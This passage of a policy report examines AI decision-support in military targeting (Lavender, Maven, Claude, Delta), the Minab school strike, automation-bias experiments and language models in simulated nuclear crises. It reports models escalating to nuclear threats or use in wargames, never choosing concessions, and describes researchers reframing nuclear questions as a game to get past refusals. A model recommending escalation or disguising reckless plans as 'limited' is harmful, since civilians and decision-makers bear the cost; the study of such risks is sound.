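In September 2024, Human Rights Watch argued that the Israeli army's digital tools relied on faulty data and that phone-location data in particular was too imprecise for military decisions. In December, The New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. It also found that the army often estimated the number of civilians near a target from phone use across the neighbourhood, without watching the building. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the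 Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

If these reports are right, a more accurate Lavender would have put fewer of the wrong people on the list, but an officer could still have approved a strike on a house full of the target's relatives.

### Maven in the war on Iran

American officials have described their own system, Maven, more openly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven replaced the eight or nine systems that commanders used to consult. Once a commander picks a target on the screen, the software identifies the unit best placed to strike it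 and drafts a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. After the strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Maven therefore contributes to almost every step of the kill chain. People still approve the strikes, and missiles and aircraft carry them out. The Pentagon official who told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop added that responsibility for any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

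*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the rate alone does not show that reviews were hasty, because staff had prepared many of these targets long before the war and can review several at once. Fourteen officers working in relays around the clock could have given each of the 1,000 targets 20 minutes.

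On April 8 the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites and 1,500 air defence targets. After the first day, the average was more than 320 a day, and staff had probably identified a growing share of these targets during the war, with less time to study them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind each target. He also thinks American leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military success. By July, the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had reportedly warned that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, although the war was continuing.

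### What did Claude do?

Accounts of Claude's part in the campaign differ. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a narrower role, scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that forces used Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up lists of targets.

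These accounts could all be broadly accurate. Suppose Claude summarises the intelligence on forty sites and another program ranks the sites using the summaries. Claude has not created any targets, but a mistake in one summary could move a site from thirtieth place to third. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the government told a court it had also used Grok, a general-purpose model made by Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran.

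### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and the pharmacy next to it. Staff had decided to close the school because of the war, but parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, then lowered the count to 156 in April, including 120 pupils. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, though many reports call it a girls' school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission also counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

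The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three entrances for the public. The yard also gained painted markings for sports, and the walls gained blue and pink decorations. By February 2026, publicly available satellite images showed that civilians used the building, and the school had had an online presence for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used those records to create the strike coordinates without checking them against recent images.

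Later reporting casts doubt on the early explanation that nobody had noticed a mistake before the Minab school strike. Albergotti's sources said in March that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. But in July, three sources told CNN that the platform where staff develop targets had repeatedly flagged intelligence that needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). KEYT, citing CNN, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why officials had ignored an analyst's concerns, and why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

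### Was AI to blame?

Officials who spoke to the New York Times in March considered new technology an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the base was a deliberate target, meaning staff had chosen it in advance, and had probably come from a list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers examined. Reports from the autumn gave AI a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) relays a finding by Pentagon investigators that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed, along with old intelligence and stale satellite images. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

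Both sets of reports could be right if people put the base on a list years ago and Maven then recommended it from that list in February. In that case, the software would not have caused the original mistake, but it might have made the site look like a new and well-supported choice. If CNN's sources are right, commanders accepted the software's recommendation but disregarded its warnings. Both choices saved time, so haste may explain the decision better than over-reliance on the software.

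Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The head of its British business has put responsibility on the militaries that use such tools, MyJoyOnline reports.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it did not break the company's rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Amodei did not know how the military had used Claude, but he thought it had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web fairly objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military used the model, though Amodei was stating a belief, and nobody has reported that a machine ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision.

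The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by November 26, according to O'Connor. Members of Congress asked for them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed that the department would withhold the report until after the November 3 elections. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school site, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. As of early July, the administration had not directly accepted blame.

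### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is a targeting support system with a broader role. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas region see what was in front of them. It now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence, and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Soldiers use it to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friendly forces from enemy ones, share live video with AI analysis, and send messages. CSIS considers it essential to a force with about 400 types of drone.

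Delta helps find, fix and track targets and connects the people who strike them, but it does not replace those people. A typical mission with one small attack drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that Delta connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in one network. Such a network makes it technically easier to remove the commander's decision later, because the data and the orders already travel through the same software.

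### How the directive would classify these systems

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, so its categories apply to the Israeli and Ukrainian systems only as a comparison.

| System | Steps the software reportedly helped with | Who approved strikes | Likely status under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Find and target, for buildings | Israeli officers | Not a weapon system |
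| Lavender and Where's Daddy? | Find, track and target, for people | Israeli officers, some in about 20 seconds | Not a weapon system |
| Maven, including Claude | Find, fix, track, target and assess; it also prepares the engagement | US commanders | Probably not a weapon system |
| Delta | Find, fix and track; it also links units for the engagement | Ukrainian commanders | Probably not a weapon system |

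As with the target ranker, if any of this software counted as part of a weapon, it would have to meet the directive's general requirements but would not need senior review. The requirements for auditable data and a clear interface are the most relevant to Minab.

The weapon itself posed no problem under the directive. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that US forces had probably used a Tomahawk cruise missile. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates people have given it is semi-autonomous at most, and this one apparently hit the place it was sent to, so even a perfect review of the missile would not have prevented the strike on the school.

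### Faults in data, models and command

On current evidence, the main fault behind the Minab strike was in the data. The target record listed a school as part of a base, so even a flawless model using that record would have proposed the wrong building. Testing the model would not reveal such a mistake. A rule to address this problem would give every target record an expiry date and require someone to check the record against recent images before a strike. Commanders bypassed the platform's existing warnings, so a stronger rule would require the software to lock an expired target until a named person had verified it again.

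According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Current models may do much better, but the gap between good and bad conditions is a reason to test a model in every setting where a unit plans to use it, and to tell officers the results. In the same article, Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

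Command faults include bypassing a warning, accepting a known error rate for a list of people to kill, and setting a high limit on civilian deaths. Better data and models cannot correct these decisions. Rules for commanders would have to specify who may override a warning, require that person to record the reason, and let investigators see the record.

Lavender shows that these faults can be hard to separate. One of Abraham's sources was troubled that the team training the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among its examples. Those labels were a fault in the data, and they would have trained the model to flag other rescue workers. But someone had also decided what the label meant, and commanders later decided that the results were good enough to use. Under a rule that covered only testing, testers might have found the mislabelling if they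 had used a stricter definition, but not if they had used the same one.

### Could these tools protect civilians?

Targeting software could also prevent strikes like the one in Minab. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Software can help because it can compare far more images and documents than a person has time to examine. Albergotti points out that a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can also compare old and new satellite images and mark changes such as a new wall or entrance. Reviewers can request this comparison when a target looks odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for the base in Minab.

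The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk, according to Crootof. ProPublica describes a programme of about 200 people, with teams in regional commands, that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and investigating mistakes afterwards. The Pentagon under Hegseth has since dismantled most of the programme. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in their AI tools and therefore don't get them.

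Even a tool that makes fewer mistakes per strike can lead to more civilian deaths if it also makes strikes easier to plan. If software halved the error rate but tripled the number of strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half. It is hard to establish whether that happened in Iran, because it would require comparing strikes planned with and without AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the use of AI in particular airstrikes, a US military spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing".

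## Does human approval keep the decision human?

Most rules treat the target ranker as support because an officer approves each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, gave the same assurance in a March 2026 post, writing that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). IAPS thinks decision-support software has escaped scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that it preserves human judgment. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

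A simple test of human approval is to put a wrong entry on the target list and see whether the officer rejects it. If the officer would approve almost anything, the software has in effect selected the target. Researchers have run versions of this test since the 1990s, but most of the participants had never approved a strike.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. An officer who approves a strike on an ambulance because the ranker labelled it a supply truck makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the officer never looks for a rocket launcher because the ranker left it off the list. Requiring approval can prevent the first kind of error but not the second, because the officer is asked to approve only targets on the list.

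People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgment, despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

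### How approval becomes nominal

A recommendation gives the officer a starting point, which influences even someone who thinks carefully. Psychologists measure this influence as the weight of advice: how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Suppose an officer expects ten civilians near a target, sees the software's estimate of two, and settles on six. The officer has lowered the estimate by four out of a possible eight, a weight of 0.5, and may now approve a strike that would have seemed disproportionate before. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average. Family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54%.

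A good track record also makes people check less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Improving the ranker could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

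Earlier studies disagree about whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure. Rosbach's team later asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI prediction. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing a wrong prediction. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI.

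Workload also matters because software lets fewer people handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues write that, with Maven, a team of 20 in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Many of those 2,000 presumably spent their time moving information around, so scrutiny probably fell by less than the number of staff did. But the smaller team still has fewer people who might notice an error, such as a target building that has become a school.

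Officers can also lack the information they need to check a recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, finds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. During the war with Iran, an analyst used AI to write an intelligence report that circulated across the US military and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). It is not publicly known how the analyst used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed before AI, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident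 while seeing less of where the data came from.

Hasty approval can also result from policy. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff follow procedures that place more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault. They think this explains Israel's use of Lavender better than automation bias among individual officers does, and that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. If they are right, training officers to resist that bias would have changed little.

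### Experiments on military judgment

The largest early experiment on a military task used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

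About 20% of people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% among those with moderate knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder or the adviser was supposedly well tested. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong.

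In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft could settle the question. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%.

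The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for efforts to train officers to use such software well, but it does not prove that training made the difference, because cadets differ from civilians in other ways. For example, they did better in the practice rounds, though the analysis adjusted for that.

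Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That rate would be a serious problem in a headquarters, but it probably overstates distrust. The number of trials analysed is almost the same as the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the rejections seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their first answers.

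Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which it had been and whether to fire a missile. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They were more reluctant to change their minds if they had first seen civilians.

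Holbrook's participants were not soldiers, and the task was not meant to resemble military procedure. They could also check the robot only against their memory, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results. An officer who can open the drone video can check the label, as the cadets could, but one who sees only the label and a score is more like Holbrook's participants.

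The biggest study of military personnel provides evidence against automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments. The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is a single study.

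These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. They are weaker evidence on whether soldiers catch mistakes, because the experiments compared two sources of advice. A person can be warier of software than of a colleague and still approve many of its errors. Giving soldiers more detail may not help, because according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

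In another field study, cadets responded to human and machine advice almost identically. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The cadets' views on how many civilians to sacrifice were not very firm.

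The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. Targeting officers are trained and have a lot at stake, so they may do better than the public. But the radiologists were also experts, and many still followed wrong suggestions.

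### The Patriot shootdowns

In the early weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The system had misclassified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so the two mistakes made up 18% of them. Patriot units did not fire at most of the aircraft that flew past, so 18% is not the share of friendly aircraft they misidentified.

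Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, described the system as having "automated operations" with a human override. A person could therefore have stopped both engagements. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, as concluding that such a system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

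In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley blames a mix of human and machine failures. According to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, the battery that hit the Tornado fired under self-defence rules, so its crew believed a missile was coming at them. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding traces the Patriot and Vincennes accidents to the way the military bought and developed the software. On that view, the crews had little chance of making up for bad design at the last moment. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and puts more weight on training, procedures and policy, since organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

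Patriot is a weapon and the ranker probably is not, but the failure was a misidentification, and identification is the ranker's main job. An officer reviewing a list of parked trucks should have far more time than a crew that thinks a missile is seconds away. That advantage disappears if headquarters uses the extra time to review more trucks.

### A thousand proposals in a day

The following figures are illustrative, because public reports do not show how many people reviewed targets in any recent war or how long they had to prepare. Suppose the ranker proposes 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. A single reviewer working all 24 hours would have 1.44 minutes per strike. Ten reviewers working in parallel would have 14.4 minutes per strike, but keeping ten seats filled around the clock takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts.

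Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that reviewers approve all 900 correct ones.

| Share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes approved | Wrong strikes as a share of all approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |

A human approves every strike in all three rows, but review that catches 20% of errors is barely better than no review. Real reviewers would also reject some correct proposals, so a commander who judged them only by the errors they caught would encourage them to reject too many.

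A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of errors, four in 100 get past both. But if both consult the same outdated record, as might happen with a building like the school in Minab, the second may miss the same 20 errors as the first.

### What meaningful review needs

An officer needs evidence that does not come from the ranker or the database behind it. The order in which the officer sees things also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making people record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. For the ranker, this would mean first showing the officer the imagery without the label or priority. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a similar step, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such a step reduced overtrust. According to Keating, Palantir changed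 Maven after the Minab strike so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That should catch some old records, but the officer still needs a separate source.

Review also takes time, which a headquarters can protect by limiting how many entries each officer handles in a shift. If the list exceeds what the officers can review within that limit, some proposals have to wait. A commander who finds the delay unacceptable in an emergency could skip part of the review, but should have to say so.

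Officers need real authority to refuse. If they must explain rejections but not approvals, approving becomes the easy choice, particularly for a captain whose general wants more targets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

Those audits depend on records of what the officer saw, for how long, and the reasons for the decision. A rejection rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking, or that the ranker is very good. To find out which, a headquarters could add known false entries to the list, with a technical block on firing at them, and measure the share that officers reject. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require this measurement.

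### Compared with what?

People also choose wrong targets without AI. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger's case for human judgment over autonomous weapons, opens 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Fatigue like that makes soldiers poor judges of what they see, but it does not affect software. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices battlefield* describes the hope that AI tools will reduce mistakes made in the confusion of battle. It also warns that soldiers may take less care if they can blame the software, and may gradually lose the skill of making moral decisions themselves.

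The ranker's errors alone are therefore not enough reason to reject it. A fair test would compare officers who use the ranker with equally trained officers who do not, giving both groups the same intelligence and time. Rosbach's experiment made a similar comparison with pathologists, and an army could run such a trial on old cases where investigators have since established what was there. It would need to count civilians wrongly targeted separately from enemy vehicles missed, since a gain in one does not make up for a loss in the other.

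The number of strikes matters too, even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. An officer could review each of the 50 properly, approve them all, and still take part in far more destruction than the slower process would have allowed. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would have held back without the software.

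## Can support systems cause escalation?

Striking more targets can provoke a larger response, even if every target is lawful. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when a border skirmish draws in air forces or a conventional war turns nuclear. Support software can contribute to escalation without firing anything, because governments act on what they think the other side is doing and how long they think they have to respond.

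### How software can widen a conflict

The simplest way a support system can cause escalation is through a false warning, such as the AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship during the Iran war. The image detector could also mislabel a column of fuel trucks near a border as missile launchers. If a commander responds by moving launchers forward, the other side faces a real threat.

Faster targeting can also leave both sides less time to decide. Suppose one country's target-ranking system can turn a satellite picture into a fire order within minutes. A neighbour that fears losing its missiles may disperse or fire them early in a crisis. Speed can also help, since a staff that finishes its analysis in ten minutes instead of two hours has more time to telephone the other side. That benefit depends on commanders using the saved time to think.

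Some software is biased towards force because of what it is built to produce. The target ranker lists only strikes. An officer can reject any of them, but waiting a day is never on the list. A language model that drafts options could include waiting, so the question is how often it does.

Two support systems can also react to each other. Suppose country A moves artillery for an exercise, and country B's software raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack. B puts its air defences on alert, which A's software scores as preparation for war. Even if officers approve every step and act sensibly on the information they have, both countries end up closer to fighting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related case, in which two countries sign an arms control agreement but each relies on its own model for advice. Neither can verify that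 the other's model won't recommend a catastrophic escalation.

Unarmed craft can start a crisis by being in the wrong place. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone, and the two governments disagreed about whose airspace it had been in. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off. People were flying that drone remotely, but if an autonomous craft crossed a disputed boundary while avoiding a storm, the other side would not know whether anyone had ordered the crossing. But Trump said that a crew on board would have made a big difference, so uncrewed craft may also make it easier for governments to avoid retaliating.

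Weapon-based rules leave out nearly all of the escalation risk from support systems. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, and neither it nor the CCW text covers false labels on an analyst's workstation. Extending the rules to cover support software would help with false warnings, but it would help less when two countries' systems react to each other, because each country can test only its own.

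### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly studied the bias towards force, by having language models choose actions in imaginary crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

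| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use (450) or higher | Reached a threat of strategic strikes (850) or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model filled 14 seats, counting both sides when it played itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single game. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 on the scale, but this may overstate how often anyone used a weapon. The scale ranks threatening strategic strikes above using tactical weapons, so a leader who went straight to the threat would apparently count as having passed 450.

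No model chose any of the eight actions that involved some concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats.

GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The deadlines also told the model that the game would soon end without giving it less time to think, so they test its response to imminent defeat more than its response to haste.

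The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that the increase was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Its output described the campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A real military staff could also plan a limited strike without allowing for errors in carrying it out.

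The rules of the game probably explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a leader who launched alone could win, which real leaders cannot count on. The rules do not explain all of the aggression, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

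*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), an earlier study by the same author, found much more restraint. Across three geopolitical scenarios in English, models chose the riskiest option, escalation, only once in more than 700 decisions. In a civilian scenario about a championship, they chose the equivalent gamble 85.6% of the time when they were losing. Payne suggested that the language of statecraft made the models more cautious, but if so, the incentives in the later game outweighed that effect.

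The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI. It tests eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in all. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

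These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because players have many chances to escalate in a long game. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 choices between the two players. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, 48% of games would include it. But a benchmark question has no opponent and no territory to win, so the two studies measure different things.

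For a headquarters, the instability of the answers may be the more useful finding. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would have no sign that the next answer might differ. A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

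Models also responded differently by country, choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

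Even the language of the prompt can affect how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one country has nuclear weapons and nine models each make a single decision in the tenth round. The researchers varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the researchers presented the decision as an academic game. A model's refusal in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how it would advise a wargaming staff.

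The 2024 studies that started this line of research used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues tested five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as leaders of invented countries. All five escalated at first, although peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones and nuclear use was rare. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found escalation risks similar to those Rivera and colleagues had found.

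### What the simulations show about real staffs

In most of these experiments, the model acts as the leader or recommends a single action. A real headquarters would be more likely to ask it to summarise intelligence or draft several options, which officers, lawyers and politicians would then discuss. They might reject an extreme suggestion, or the suggestion might make the next most forceful option look moderate. The simulations cannot show which is more likely, because no person reads the advice and decides what to do.

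The evidence comparing models with people is also weak. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same scenarios, and Payne's game had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison, but with older models and a different crisis. Without human answers to the same scenarios, it is unclear whether a 20% rate of nuclear threats is higher or lower than what experienced officers would recommend.

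Fixed options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all topics, the models often used it to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A staff officer would want that kind of answer, but a multiple-choice test normally rules it out.

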